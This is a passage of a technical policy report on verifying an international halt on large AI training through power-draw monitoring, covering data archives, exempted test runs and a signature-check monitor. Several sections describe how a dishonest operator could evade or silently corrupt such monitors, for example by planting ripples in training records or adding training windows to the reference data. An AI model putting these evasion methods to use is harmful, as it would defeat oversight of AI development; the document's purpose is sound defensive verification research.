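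The newest collections have better labels but cover smaller runs. *LLM-PowerTrace* contains 1,788 fine-tuning runs, mostly on four chips each, and 405 inference runs, with full settings and the times of events such as saving the model. Vercellino and colleagues recorded programs from MLPerf, a widely used set of standard AI benchmarks, running on up to 64 chips. MLPerf's own power results are less useful here because, according to *LLM-PowerTrace*, they are mostly energy totals.

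| Source | Chips | Power readings | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choukse and colleagues | One very large job | A few minutes, relative scale | Training |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,000 | Swings described in words | Causes of interruptions |
| *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* | 4,704 | Every 15 seconds | Job logs, no user-facing inference |
| Samsi and colleagues | 448 | 10 a second per chip | Job logs, 3,430 labeled training jobs |
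| Vercellino and colleagues | 4 to 64 | 10 a second | Benchmark settings, training and inference |
| *LLM-PowerTrace* | Mostly 1 to 4 | 10 a second per chip | Full settings, training and inference |

None of these sources combines thousands of chips with several readings a second and labels for both training and inference. A verifier could use them to find mistakes in a tool, but not to show that the tool works on a large cluster.

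### Why ordinary logs lose the cadence

Suppose that a job on 50,000 chips draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating, repeats this cycle once a second, and computes 70% of the time. Its average power over any minute is

0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 7 = 26.6 megawatts.

A job with a constant draw of 26.6 megawatts would produce exactly the same log. If the cycle is slightly longer or shorter than a second, up to about 0.5% of the swing survives the averaging, but one reading a minute is too infrequent to reveal a one-second rhythm. Samsi and colleagues list two older public collections with chip readings taken once a minute, from Microsoft's Philly clusters and the Blue Waters supercomputer. Even Acme's 15-second interval is short enough only for cycles longer than 30 seconds.

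A data center may measure power quickly but keep only a slow log. According to Ardestani and colleagues, the one-second averages that Meta logs for its racks come from readings taken every tenth of a second, which would be fast enough. To estimate a rack's true power, Meta reduces each minute to its 70th percentile, which best matches its more accurate panel meters. This is sensible for managing a power budget, but a company with similar equipment might be able to make a useful archive by saving the fast readings, without installing new meters.

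Logs with infrequent readings still contain some information about training. Large runs regularly save the model's weights to storage, and the chips may do little else during each save. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) shows that chip power during pretraining was steady between saves and dropped quickly at each one. A log with a reading every 15 seconds could capture these drops if they last long enough. But developers have good reason to shorten these pauses. Shanghai AI Laboratory built a system that saves the weights in the background, which made saving 3.6 to 58.7 times faster. A detector based on the pauses would therefore probably miss newer runs.

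Logs with low time resolution are more useful for labeling other data. For example, if a grid operator has a high-resolution recording of a site's power use, the company's job log can show which hours of the recording cover training.

### What a useful archive contains

The company should record the following for each run:

| Record | How often | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Power at the racks and switchboards | 10 readings a second, each averaged over at most 0.1 seconds | Finding the iteration cadence |
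| The chips' own counters | Once a second | Testing telemetry classifiers |
| Supply current of a few chips | One minute at a time, with a fast probe | Finding optimizer updates |
| Data through each network port | At least once a second | Finding gradient exchanges |
| Job log | At every start, stop, save and failure | Labeling the recordings |
| Hardware inventory | Once, and after every change | Showing which chips each meter covers |

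Ten readings a second are enough to capture even power swings at 3 hertz, the upper end of the range where Choukse and colleagues found most of them. All the instruments should share one clock, because an error of a few seconds in the job log could give a short window the wrong label.

The job log should include the size of the model, the number of chips, how the run divides the work among them, and how many batches they process between weight updates. Without these details, a developer can't tell why the tool missed a run. The inventory should also list batteries, filler programs and other smoothing equipment, and whether each was on. A recording made while a filler program like Meta's was running would contain training with almost no cadence. The archive should include such recordings, but the verifier must be able to tell them apart from the others.

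Each site should also record ordinary inference with the same meters, so that a classifier can't score well just by learning to recognize the companies. These recordings should include work likely to cause false alarms. For example, *LLM-PowerTrace* describes a regular rhythm in the power use of servers that process requests in groups of a fixed size. The requests in each group start together and finish at about the same time before the next group begins, so power rises and falls with each group.

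Storage is not a serious obstacle. At ten readings a second and eight bytes per reading, a meter produces about 7 megabytes a day. A site the size of Meta's, with 2,300 rack meters and 60 at the switchboards, would produce about 16 gigabytes a day, or 900 gigabytes over a 54-day run, which is less than half the size of the MIT collection. Only the fast current probe produces too much data to record continuously, because it takes ten million readings a second, or more than a gigabyte a minute.

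A company should save records of whole runs, including failed starts and slow days. If it keeps only a few hours when training went smoothly, the tool will perform better in the test than it would in use.

### Testing a finished tool on unseen companies

Developers who can examine the test records will tend to adapt their tool to them, even without meaning to. The archive therefore needs a custodian who doesn't build tools. The test could go like this:

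1. The custodian gives the developers labeled records from some of the companies. The custodian keeps back all the records of at least one other company, which used a type of chip that does not occur in the developers' share.
2. The developers fit the tool, set its alarm threshold and hand over the finished program. From then on, nobody may change it.
3. The custodian cuts the remaining records into pieces of equal length and removes names, dates and labels. Otherwise the tool could pick out training by the length of the file.
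4. The custodian runs the program, compares its alarms with the job logs, and reports the share of training runs that it detected. The report also gives the number of false alarms per day for each kind of permitted work.

If the tool fails on records from a new company using a new type of chip, the cause could be the company's software or the chip. To find out which, the custodian can also test the tool on a familiar type of chip at a new company and on a new type at a familiar company. Testing an improved version requires fresh records, so the custodian should divide the archive into several sealed parts and open one for each serious attempt.

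Counting each job in a log as a separate trial can overstate the number of trials. If the Llama 3 run had restarted as a new job after each of its 466 interruptions, the log would list 467 training jobs. A tool that detected all of them would seem to have a detection rate of at least 99.4%, but all the jobs would belong to a single run with much the same settings. On one of Acme's two clusters, pretraining accounted for 3.2% of jobs, or roughly 640. Many of these were probably new attempts at the same few runs, since about 40% of all jobs at Acme failed.

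Runs from one company may also resemble each other, because its engineers reuse software and settings. If the correlation between runs is 0.1, 60 runs from one company provide only about as much evidence as nine independent runs. Ten runs from each of six companies would be much better evidence.

A custodian can use the same archive to estimate how quickly a tool becomes outdated. For example, the developers could fit one version only to runs from before 2025, and the custodian could test it on runs from 2026. If it detects 98% of the runs from 2024 but only 80% of those from 2026, a verifier should not expect a tool fitted in 2026 to work well in 2030. Training methods might change more slowly during a halt, so this estimate could be too pessimistic.

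The archive can also help determine how small a hidden run a building meter can detect, which the simulation left open. The power of separate groups of chips adds up at the meter, so the custodian can add a recording of training on 1,000 chips to a recording of inference on 99,000. The inference recording includes whatever correlation exists between real servers. The custodian can repeat this with smaller and smaller runs to find the point where the tool begins to fail.

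### Trade secrets

Some companies have little to contribute. Vercellino and colleagues note that the owners of shared data centers often know little about how individual racks or servers are used. Other companies may withhold their records to protect trade secrets.

The companies have some reason to worry. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites earlier work in which observers worked out the design of a neural network from a chip's magnetic field. Readings from a slow meter on a building reveal less, but a competitor could still learn from them how long a training step takes and roughly how large the run was. The fast recordings of electrical current reveal more, so the custodian should protect them more strictly.

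Companies can keep some details secret with little loss to the verifier. A company can remove the units from its power curves, since the tracker uses only relative strength. MIT removed or replaced names and job numbers before publishing its data. Developers could also send their tool to the custodian and receive only the scores, without seeing the sealed records. But they still need some recordings with full details to learn from.

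### Records from someone with a motive to mislead

A state that expects to train in secret could try to corrupt the archive. It might add a faint ripple at 1.3 hertz to all its training records, so that a classifier learns to rely on the ripple and later misses training without it. It might label some training as inference, which would raise the alarm threshold. Or it could contribute only runs with an unusually strong cadence, so that the tool passes a test that is too easy.

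Operators can make later changes to a file detectable by computing its cryptographic fingerprint and depositing the fingerprint with several governments on the day of the recording. If anyone changes the file, it will no longer match. This doesn't show that the file was accurate to begin with, because a file that was false when it was recorded will still match its fingerprint.

Independent measurements are better evidence, and utilities such as Dominion already make some. If a company's record of a run shows a certain cadence, the verifier can look for it in the utility's data for those hours. The rack meter readings should also add up to the switchboard meter reading, and the chips' own counters should rise and fall with both. Someone who forges one record would have to forge all the others to match.

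Total energy is a weak check on what the chips were doing. Kimpson and colleagues explain in their paper on covert compute that the energy needed for one arithmetic operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Very different jobs can therefore use the same total energy.

The verifier could also ask the company to repeat part of a recorded run. The company would load weights saved during the original run and train for five minutes on the same cluster while the verifier took measurements with its own meters. On 16,000 H100s this would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the size at which the MIRI draft requires approval, so it would be possible even during a halt if the cluster and software still exist. The company wouldn't know in advance which part the verifier would choose, so it would have to be able to reproduce the whole recording.

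Developers should not use a state's records to fit or adjust the tool that will monitor that state. This limits the damage from any remaining forgery, because a ripple planted in the records can't influence a tool that was built without them. The custodian can still test the tool on those records, but should report the results separately because the state may have left out its difficult runs.

The most trustworthy records come from meters that the verifier installs before the halt. Even ten runs recorded this way would let the custodian check whether the tool performs about as well on them as on the records that companies supplied.

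### Disguised runs and newer methods

Companies that train legally have no reason to hide it, so an archive of their runs contains no deliberate disguises. Kimpson and colleagues make the same point about published studies of power use, which researchers carried out largely under cooperative conditions. Even if a tool detects every run in the archive, its detection rate could be much lower against a state that tries to evade it. Testers can imitate an operator who hides a small run among other work by mixing a training record with records of inference. They can't imitate a changed training schedule this way, because it alters what the chips do from moment to moment, so they have to run that kind of disguise on real chips.

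The archive also becomes outdated. The V100s in the MIT collection and the A100s at Acme are already several generations old, and most of MIT's labeled jobs trained image models. A failure on old records is still informative, because there is little reason to trust a tool with anything harder if it can't find ordinary training from 2026.

### If the halt begins without an archive

The first step would be an order to preserve data. Companies and utilities routinely delete old measurements, so the order should take effect when the states sign the agreement. It should cover job logs, power logs at any sampling rate, and the utilities' high-speed grid recordings. States could hand over the inventory and the logs together with the register of clusters that the MIRI draft requires.

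If the ban starts some weeks after the agreement is signed, the verifier should use that time to record the training runs still in progress. A few portable meters at the switchboards of ten large data centers could collect more data on full-size training runs in a month than all public sources contain. The companies would have little time to prepare false records, though they might stop their runs early.

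After the halt begins, the verifier can still collect records of everything except large training runs. It can record inference at full scale, replaying public logs of user requests to make the workload more realistic. One log, BurstGPT, covers more than 10 million requests over 213 days, and *LLM-PowerTrace* has already replayed part of it on its own servers. Records of small training runs would come from the public collections and the ladder of test clusters.

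With only this evidence, the verifier should claim that the tool works on clusters up to about the largest size tested, and treat any claim about larger clusters as a prediction. Some old utility recordings might support that prediction if the job logs survive to label them. Otherwise, the verifier would need permission for a few new runs at full size.

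## Running exempted test runs that leave no usable model

An exempted test run is a large, training-like run that the agreement allows only for testing the tools. Its total compute is easy to keep small, since five minutes on 100,000 H100s uses 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1% of the ban's threshold. It is harder to ensure that the operator doesn't end up with a better model.

### What the published draft allows

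The training article of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, does not mention runs for testing verification tools. Above 10^24 FLOP, the technical body may grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Members of the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, can veto these exceptions. A variant of the draft requires a two-thirds vote of the council and does not mention test runs either. The drafters wrote no rules for such tests but would probably accept them, because under another article the technical body must lead research on better monitoring.

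A run of this size needs only the written approval of the US and Chinese inspectors, not an exception from the ban. Either country can refuse, and could therefore block the test of a tool that would later monitor it. It would be safer for the states to agree on a whole series of tests when they sign the agreement.

Some ordinary rules in the MIRI draft would also hinder test runs. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the facility, so they could not leave with their own recordings. The operator must hand over copies of the model on request, including the final one, but a test run should leave no model to hand over. The run may use only approved techniques, so testers could not try the tool on a newer training method until the technical body approved it.

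A more serious gap is that the draft's definition of training requires a process that optimizes weights, so it arguably doesn't cover runs whose results are discarded. An operator caught training in secret could then claim to have discarded the updates. The agreement should treat any large run that computes gradients as training, and exempt only the tests that the parties have announced.

### Five kinds of test run

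| Design | What it reproduces | What it cannot test | What it could teach the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short burst of real training | The full training step on the full cluster | Slow drift, failures and restarts | How to start a very large run |
| Run that discards every update | The same computing and data exchange, if the program is right | Changes that come as a model learns | How to run the cluster, but not whether the training works |
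| Training on random data | The same program on the same cluster | Power use and timing with real data | The same as a run that discards updates |
| Repeat of an old public recipe | A whole run, from first step to last | Newer methods and the largest clusters | Practice with methods that everyone knows |
| Artificial load | The power pattern at the meter | Current probes, telemetry and network taps | How to imitate training |

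A burst of real training is more faithful than any other test of the same length. At one step a second, a five-minute burst takes 300 steps. A model that starts from random weights learns little in 300 steps, however many chips are used. For comparison, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on public training software, describes a run whose last stage alone took about 28,000 steps. A burst is dangerous when it starts from a strong existing model and trains it further on well-chosen data. It would use 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, an eighth of what the MIRI draft allows for further training of old models, and 300 steps could be enough to teach such a model something new.

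A single burst also covers only one stage of a run. In the Olmo run, each step processed about 1 million tokens at first and 25 million at the end. On a fixed number of chips, the later steps would take many times longer, which would slow the iteration cadence. A test series should therefore include bursts with several batch sizes.

Repeating an old training recipe can cover all the stages of training. The Olmo model has 23 billion weights, uses 3.2 billion of them for each token, and was trained on about 2.07 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active weight per token, a complete repeat would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would need approval but no exception from the ban. On 4,096 H100s at 40% utilization, it would take about seven hours. The resulting model would be much like one the developers have already made, and the inspectors could destroy it anyway.

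Old recipes don't fit the largest clusters because their batches are too small. Dividing a batch of 1 million tokens among 4,096 chips gives each chip about 256 tokens per step, too few to keep it busy. On 100,000 chips, even the largest Olmo batch would leave only about 250 tokens per chip. Old recipes are therefore best for long tests at moderate size, where the tool has to handle hours of slow chips and restarts.

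An artificial load imitates the pattern of training without training a model. The chips multiply matrices for 0.7 seconds, wait for 0.3 seconds and repeat, all on a common clock. Testers could do this hundreds of times, at any size and on any cluster, which makes it the best way to find a badly installed meter or undeclared smoothing equipment. For example, they could check whether a switchboard meter detects 1,000 chips that pulse while the others do inference. But the testers choose the pattern themselves, so if real training looks different from what they expect, the tool will pass this test and still fail in use.

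### Computing every update and throwing it away

Discarding the weight updates gives most of the realism of a burst without producing an improved model. The simplest way to do this is to set the step size in the update rule to zero. The chips then do all the work of a training step, but every weight keeps its old value. Testers can therefore run an existing model on ordinary text and finish with the same model.

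In November 2026, Kimpson reported that his signature check flagged every window of a run that discarded all its updates, just as it did for ordinary training. The result comes from one small model on one chip.

The type of detector also limits the finding. Kimpson's signature check raised alarms even on programs unrelated to AI, so the result shows that a discarded-update run doesn't look like the declared inference, but not that it looks the same as training. A better test would be to fit a classifier to tell recordings of discarded-update runs from recordings of training. If it does no better than guessing, the discarded-update run is a good substitute. Kimpson has published his recordings, so anyone could try this now for a single chip.

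In a large cluster, unlike on a single chip, the chips often have to send one another the new weights after an update. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* lists both this exchange and the exchange of gradients as happening once per optimizer step. A program that deletes the updates too early would skip the exchange of weights, so the power would dip for a shorter time than in real training. With a step size of zero, the chips still send the weights, even though the weights haven't changed.

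Testers can check this on small clusters, where real training is legal. They would run the same job twice at each of three sizes (8, 64 and 512 chips), once keeping the updates and once discarding them, and compare the two recordings. If the differences are no larger than those between two ordinary runs, and don't grow with the number of chips, it is reasonable to discard updates in full-size runs.

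Because of this close resemblance, inspectors can't use the power meter to confirm that the operator discarded the updates, so they have to check the weights. With a step size of zero this is easy, because a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights must be identical before and after the run.

An operator might still secretly save the gradients and apply them later. That would achieve little, because all the gradients come from the same starting weights and together make up a single update computed from a very large batch. By a formula that Kimpson and colleagues use, a batch of size B makes

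B / (B + B_noise)

of the progress of a perfect step, where B_noise measures how much the gradients vary from one piece of data to another. If an ordinary batch is as large as B_noise, it makes half of that progress. Three hundred such batches added together make 99.7% of it. The operator would have stolen the equivalent of about two ordinary steps.

### Why the numbers in the test matter

Random data seem to offer a simpler safeguard. A model can't learn anything useful from text without patterns, so the operator would gain nothing by keeping the updates. If both sides contributed to the starting value of the random number generator, neither could smuggle in real data. The drawback is that a chip's power use depends on the numbers it multiplies, so a test on random data can give the wrong signal.

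Kimpson and colleagues start from the usual formula for a chip's power in their study of covert computation:

power = α × C × V² × f + static power.

Here C is the capacitance of the circuits, V is the voltage, f is the clock frequency and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. The more similar the numbers a circuit multiplies one after another, the fewer of its bits change and the lower α is.

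*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found that power depends less on the values in a matrix than on how much they change from one row or column to the next. A matrix with random values in half its entries, spread evenly among the others, drew as much power as a fully random one. Power dropped sharply when the random entries were all given the same value.

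The numbers a chip multiplies can greatly affect how much power it draws. *Supercharging Olmo-core* cites an earlier test on an A100 in which multiplying random matrices drew 67% more power than multiplying matrices with fixed values. Suppose an H100 draws 700 watts while computing and 140 while communicating, a swing of 560 watts. If fixed values reduced its draw while computing by the same proportion, to about 420 watts, the swing would be only 280 watts. An artificial load that multiplies constants could therefore make a good tool look bad, while one that multiplies fully random numbers could make the tool look better than it is if real training draws less power.

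The numbers can also change the timing. The Olmo developers were comparing two ways of sending data between chips when one of them appeared to make the matrix multiplications faster. It turned out that the two programs were multiplying different numbers, because one of them had never filled its weights with sensible values. With the same values in both, the advantage disappeared. In a separate test on one NVIDIA B300, they changed nothing but the weights:

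| Weights | Time for a grouped multiplication |
|---|---|
| Random, normally distributed | 31.1 milliseconds |
| Random, uniformly distributed | 31.7 milliseconds |
| All the same value | 20.6 milliseconds |
| All zero | 18.9 milliseconds |

If a one-second training step contains 0.7 seconds of such multiplications, using zeros would shorten the step to about 0.73 seconds and raise the cadence from 1 to 1.4 hertz. The developers think zeros may run faster because numbers that draw more power push the chip to its power limit, where it lowers its clock frequency, but they didn't measure this. They also ran each case only once, with five timed repetitions.

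Training on random text is less extreme than any of these cases. The model converts each token into a list of numbers from its own weights before it multiplies anything, so even random text leads to fairly ordinary values. Power use probably changes little in most models. It may change more in models that send each token to only a few of their parts, called experts, because the choice of expert depends on the text. Random text could spread the tokens differently among the experts and change how long the chips spend exchanging data.

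Random data is therefore the second choice for full-size tests. A run that discards its updates avoids the problem because it can use real text and the weights of a finished model. If negotiators insist on random data, testers should first run the same job with real and random text on a few dozen chips and measure the difference. In either case, they should load the same weights in every run they want to compare, a rule the Olmo developers drew from their own mistake.

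### A sample protocol

The following example tests a building meter on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The meter makes twelve five-minute recordings. During six of them the cluster computes training steps and discards the updates, and during the other six it runs ordinary inference.

1. **Notice.** Sixty days ahead, the technical body tells all parties to the agreement the site, the chips, the date and the FLOP limit. It also warns the grid operator, because the power may swing by 20 megawatts or more.
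2. **Code.** Specialists from both sides read the training program, build it together and record its fingerprint. The program uses published methods and the weights of a public model. The file also fixes the batch sizes and which chip does which part of the work.
3. **Predictions.** The team that built the tool fixes its alarm threshold and deposits its predictions with someone outside the team.
4. **Sensors.** Each side brings two identical meters. The other side picks one at random for installation and may take the second apart. Both sides seal the installed meters and check them with an artificial load.
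5. **Isolation.** The operator disconnects the cluster from outside networks and removes all drives that the chips could write to. The starting weights come from a read-only copy.
6. **Runs.** Witnesses from both sides draw lots for the order of the twelve recordings and don't tell the tool's team. The program stops by itself after five minutes, and any witness can have the power cut earlier. If a run fails, it counts as a failure and nobody may adjust the program.
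7. **Weights.** After every training-like run, the witnesses compare the fingerprint of the weights with the original.
8. **Destruction.** The operator switches off the chips for an hour, which erases their memory. Only the sensor recordings, the job log and the fingerprints leave the building.
9. **Results.** Within thirty days, all parties receive the recordings, the predictions and the tool's alarms, including those from failed runs.

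The six training-like runs total about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, well below 10^24. The last step has a precedent in START I, the treaty that limited American and Soviet missiles. According to the commentary in the MIRI draft, the two sides shared almost all the measurements their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment and information needed to read them.

Foreign witnesses are likely to be the most contested part of these test runs. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. A visitor to a data center could learn how its network is built or how the operator cools the chips. Using public code and a public model would reduce the amount of secret information at risk. The parties could also choose a cluster that does no sensitive work, but they would then have to show that the results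 apply to the clusters they are worried about.

### Objections to any exemption

An operator could use test runs to hide real training. Under the sample protocol, this would be hard at the test site, because 100,000 chips would have to run for seven hours to reach 10^24 FLOP, with foreign witnesses in the building. It would be easier to train at another site while the inspectors are busy, or to claim that an alarm came from the test. The notice should therefore list the exact chips and times, and inspectors should investigate every other alarm as usual.

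The concern about know-how is harder to dismiss. During a halt, engineers would gradually lose the skills needed to train models on thousands of chips, and that loss would slow down a state that decided to break the agreement. Test runs would preserve some of these skills and keep training software working on new chips.

How much an operator learns from a test run depends on the run's design. *Supercharging Olmo-core* describes a fault in which one batch overwrote data that an earlier batch still needed, producing wrong gradients that could still look like ordinary numbers. Developers find such faults partly by watching whether the model learns as expected. When a run discards its updates, the model never learns, so engineers get much less of this feedback. The technical body could further limit what the operator learns by using its own staff and an old version of the software, and by forbidding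 improvements between tests.

Engineers would still gain some know-how from the test runs. But the MIRI draft already allows real training up to 10^24 FLOP with approval, which would teach them much more than half an hour of discarded updates. The additional risk comes mainly from the size of the cluster. If the parties think the risk is too high, they could limit the tests to 16,000 chips and accept a less certain prediction for larger clusters.

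Critics could also say, correctly, that six runs are too few to measure the detection rate precisely. Six detections in six runs show only that the rate is at least 61%, with 95% confidence. The blind order adds some evidence that the tool works at all, because a team that knew there were six runs of each kind would sort all twelve correctly by guessing only once in 924 attempts.

The main use of the six runs is to check predictions from smaller clusters. Suppose that the power swing on 4,096 chips was 860 kilowatts. The prediction for 100,000 chips depends on how well the chips stay in step:

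| Growth each time the cluster becomes eight times as large | Predicted swing on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 8 times (perfectly in step) | 21 megawatts |
| 6 times (partly in step) | 13 megawatts |
| 2.8 times (independent) | 4 megawatts |

A single five-minute run can distinguish these three cases, even with a mediocre meter. If the swing, the cadence and the noise from inference all match the model's predictions, the verifier has good reason to trust the model. It can then use the model, together with hundreds of small runs, to estimate the detection rate at full size. The six runs should differ in batch size and in how they divide the work. Their recordings would also be useful as positive controls, which are known examples of training that a verifier can use to check that a monitor still works.

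A single run in which a prediction fails is enough to show that the verifier can't yet rely on the tool for clusters of this size.

### Two nuclear precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over measurement in the 1980s. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, a disagreement over verification was holding up ratification, and specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help resolve it. They agreed on a set of experiments that would let each side judge the accuracy of the other's methods.

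The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988. According to a US statement from that day (Reagan Library, 1988), scientists from each country would measure the yield at the other's test site. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX, which calculates the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. Both teams brought their own monitoring equipment (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*).

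The second explosion took place at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk on September 14. The same day, in another statement at the Reagan Library (1988), the US government declared that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX. The US was hardly an independent judge, since CORRTEX was the method it preferred. The treaty entered into force more than two years later, in December 1990. Before the first test of an AI monitor, the parties should agree on what result would count as a success, so that neither side can declare success on its own terms.

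Both governments also worried about what the instruments might reveal. A list of documents at the US National Archives includes a memo on "intrusiveness issues", an evaluation of an "anti-intrusion device" and a record of data handed to the Soviet side on five diskettes. Negotiators could expect similar arguments about electrical current probes, which record far more detail than a building's electricity meter.

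The Joint Verification Experiment is a good precedent for testing a disputed tool jointly, with each side's own instruments and only two explosions. It is a weaker precedent for exemptions, because the treaty already allowed nuclear tests of up to 150 kilotons, so the experiment did not need one. The instruments only had to measure the size of a known nuclear explosion, which is easier than recognizing training among many kinds of legal work, as a training monitor must. Neither side tried to disguise its explosion, so the experiment could not show how well the methods would work against a cheat.

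The Non-Proliferation Experiment of 1993 is closer to a run that discards its updates, because it used a harmless substitute. On September 22, the US Department of Energy set off 1.29 million kilograms of chemical explosive 389 meters below Rainier Mesa in Nevada. The explosion released about 1.1 kilotons of energy, according to *Comparison of chemical and nuclear explosions*. Coleman and Larson (1994) write in *The Chemical Kiloton Experiment* that the purpose was to compare the explosion with records of nuclear tests of similar size at the same place.

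At a seismic station in Wyoming, more than 800 kilometers away, the substitute's signal was indistinguishable from that of a nuclear explosion. But it was stronger than a nuclear explosion of the same energy would have produced. *Regional seismic observations of the Non-Proliferation Experiment at the Livermore NTS Network* applied the usual formulas for nuclear tests and estimated 2.2 to 2.3 kilotons, about twice the real figure. A separate estimate in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory seismic yield determination for the NPE* was 1.9 kilotons, with a standard deviation of 19%.

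Random data could mislead testers of a training monitor in the same way, by producing a recognizable signal of the wrong strength. The seismologists could measure the difference only because they had records of real nuclear tests nearby. Verifiers would also need recordings of real training on a comparable cluster, which is another reason to make them before a halt begins.

Outsiders could check the chemical explosion more easily than they could check a test run. Seismic waves cross borders, so Fyen and Mykkeltveit could report on the explosion from Norway in *Observations at NORSAR of the 22 September 1993 NPE/CKE explosion* (1993). The Department of Energy also published *The Non-Proliferation Experiment* (1994), which contains its initial findings and summaries of the studies presented at a symposium. Only the local utility and people inside the data center could record a test run's power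 swings, so states without witnesses there would have to rely on the recordings they receive.

The substitutes also differ in how easily someone could misuse them. No amount of chemical explosive can become a nuclear weapon, but a cluster that discards its updates has everything it needs for real training. An operator could start real training by changing the step size, a single number in the program.

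## Checking declared inference instead of recognizing training

A detector that recognizes training needs examples of training, or a good prediction of what training looks like on a large cluster. A verifier can avoid much of this problem by checking whether the chips do only what their operator declared. If an operator declares that a cluster serves two language models and is otherwise idle, the verifier needs recordings of those two services and of idle chips, all of which stay legal during a halt. The check then flags anything else, whether training, cryptocurrency mining or a third language model.

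This kind of signature check should also be harder to fool than a classifier, because hidden training has to look like the particular work that the operator declared. To get past a classifier, it only has to look unlike the training in the fitting data.

### A model fitted only to permitted work

Kimpson found no earlier test of a signature check on signals measured outside the chip, so he ran one. He recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one NVIDIA H200 across 62 runs. The declared work was generating answers, processing prompts and idling. In the other runs, the chip ran undisguised training, training disguised in one of five ways, or unrelated work.

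The check works on five-second windows, each reduced to 25 features:

1. **Fitting.** An isolation forest receives 680 windows of declared work and nothing else. Each of its 500 trees picks features and cut points at random and keeps dividing the windows. A window that is unlike the others ends up alone after a few cuts.
2. **Scoring.** A new window gets the score 2^(−d/c), where d is the average number of cuts that isolate it and c is the average for a data set of that size. A typical window scores about 0.5 and an unusual one scores higher.
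3. **Setting the threshold.** Kimpson scored 340 more windows of declared work from a different day and chose the value that 5% of them exceeded, which was 0.629. The check therefore flags a window if isolating it takes less than about two thirds of the usual number of cuts.
4. **Monitoring.** The window moves forward one second at a time, and an alarm starts when the check has flagged three of the last five windows.

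The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows under every disguise. It flagged every window of the three runs in which training and inference shared the chip as separate processes.

Kimpson also ran the check continuously on a day of recordings he had set aside for testing. They contained 192 short episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, between stretches of declared inference. The recording cut off four of them, and the monitor caught the other 188 with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. For 47 of the 188, the alarm was already on when the episode began, probably because of the previous one, so they are weaker evidence. The test day had no episodes in which training ran beside inference as a separate process, a disguise Kimpson had tested only on the recordings he used for development.

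The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The chip generated answers for less than half an hour and processed no prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in a busy data center.

The margin between permitted and hidden work was also small. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and training and unrelated programs scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest score of the best-hidden run was 0.658, against a threshold of 0.629. That threshold came from two recordings, and resampling them gave thresholds from 0.545 to 0.641.

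An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When the chip ran unrelated programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and its scores were no help in distinguishing those programs from training. A signature check is therefore practical only if the agreement requires operators to declare everything they run. Inspectors would still have to find out whether an alarm came from training or from a maintenance job the operator forgot to declare.

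### Loud and silent failures

The check depends on its reference, which consists of the recordings that fit the model and those that set the threshold. Kimpson removed some kinds of declared work from each part to see how the monitor would fail:

| Work used to fit the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training episodes | Alarms on declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, prompts and idling | Generation and idling | All 188 caught | One in 8.8 hours |
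| Generation only | Generation only | Alarm already on at the start of 164 | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Generation only | Generation and idling | All 188 missed | None |

If inspectors record only answer generation, but the operator also declared that the chip would sometimes be idle, the monitor treats idling as undeclared work and its alarm is almost always on when the chip is idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. It makes the monitor useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

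The mistake becomes dangerous if inspectors leave idling out when they fit the model but include it when they set the threshold. Idling is unlike anything the model was fitted on, so it scores high. The threshold must leave 95% of the second set of recordings below it, so it rises from 0.569 to 0.786, which is above the scores of all the hidden training. The monitor then misses all of it and raises no alarms on declared work, so its results look the same as those of a working monitor when nobody is cheating.

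A dishonest operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while inspectors record the reference. The threshold is especially vulnerable because only 17 of the 340 windows that set it are allowed to lie above it. Kimpson added 18 windows (90 seconds) of ordinary training. They scored higher than nearly all the declared work and filled the top 5%, so the threshold rose to the lower end of the training scores. The monitor then missed every window of the hidden run in which training and inference shared the chip without pauses.

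A stricter threshold is even easier to corrupt. If only 1% of the declared windows may exceed it, four windows of training are enough to hide the same run, so a verifier who wants fewer false alarms has to guard these recordings more carefully.

Corrupting the model usually takes more training. When Kimpson added 50 training windows (about four minutes' worth) to the 680 used for fitting, the check no longer flagged ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, but it still flagged every window of low-rank adaptation. To hide the run without pauses, he had to add about 1,000 windows, so that training made up 60% of the fitting data.

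### Positive controls close to the declared work

A monitor that raises no alarms may be working well or may have failed silently. Verifiers can find out which by running some training on purpose as a positive control. Kimpson's working monitor flagged every window of ordinary training, while the monitor whose threshold had risen because of idling flagged 0.17% of them, so a single control run would have exposed the failure.

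Ordinary training is too easy to detect to reveal some failures. After the 18 training windows had corrupted the threshold, the monitor still flagged at least 99.66% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run completely. Inspectors who used only ordinary training as a control would have concluded that the monitor worked. A control therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training it represents does.

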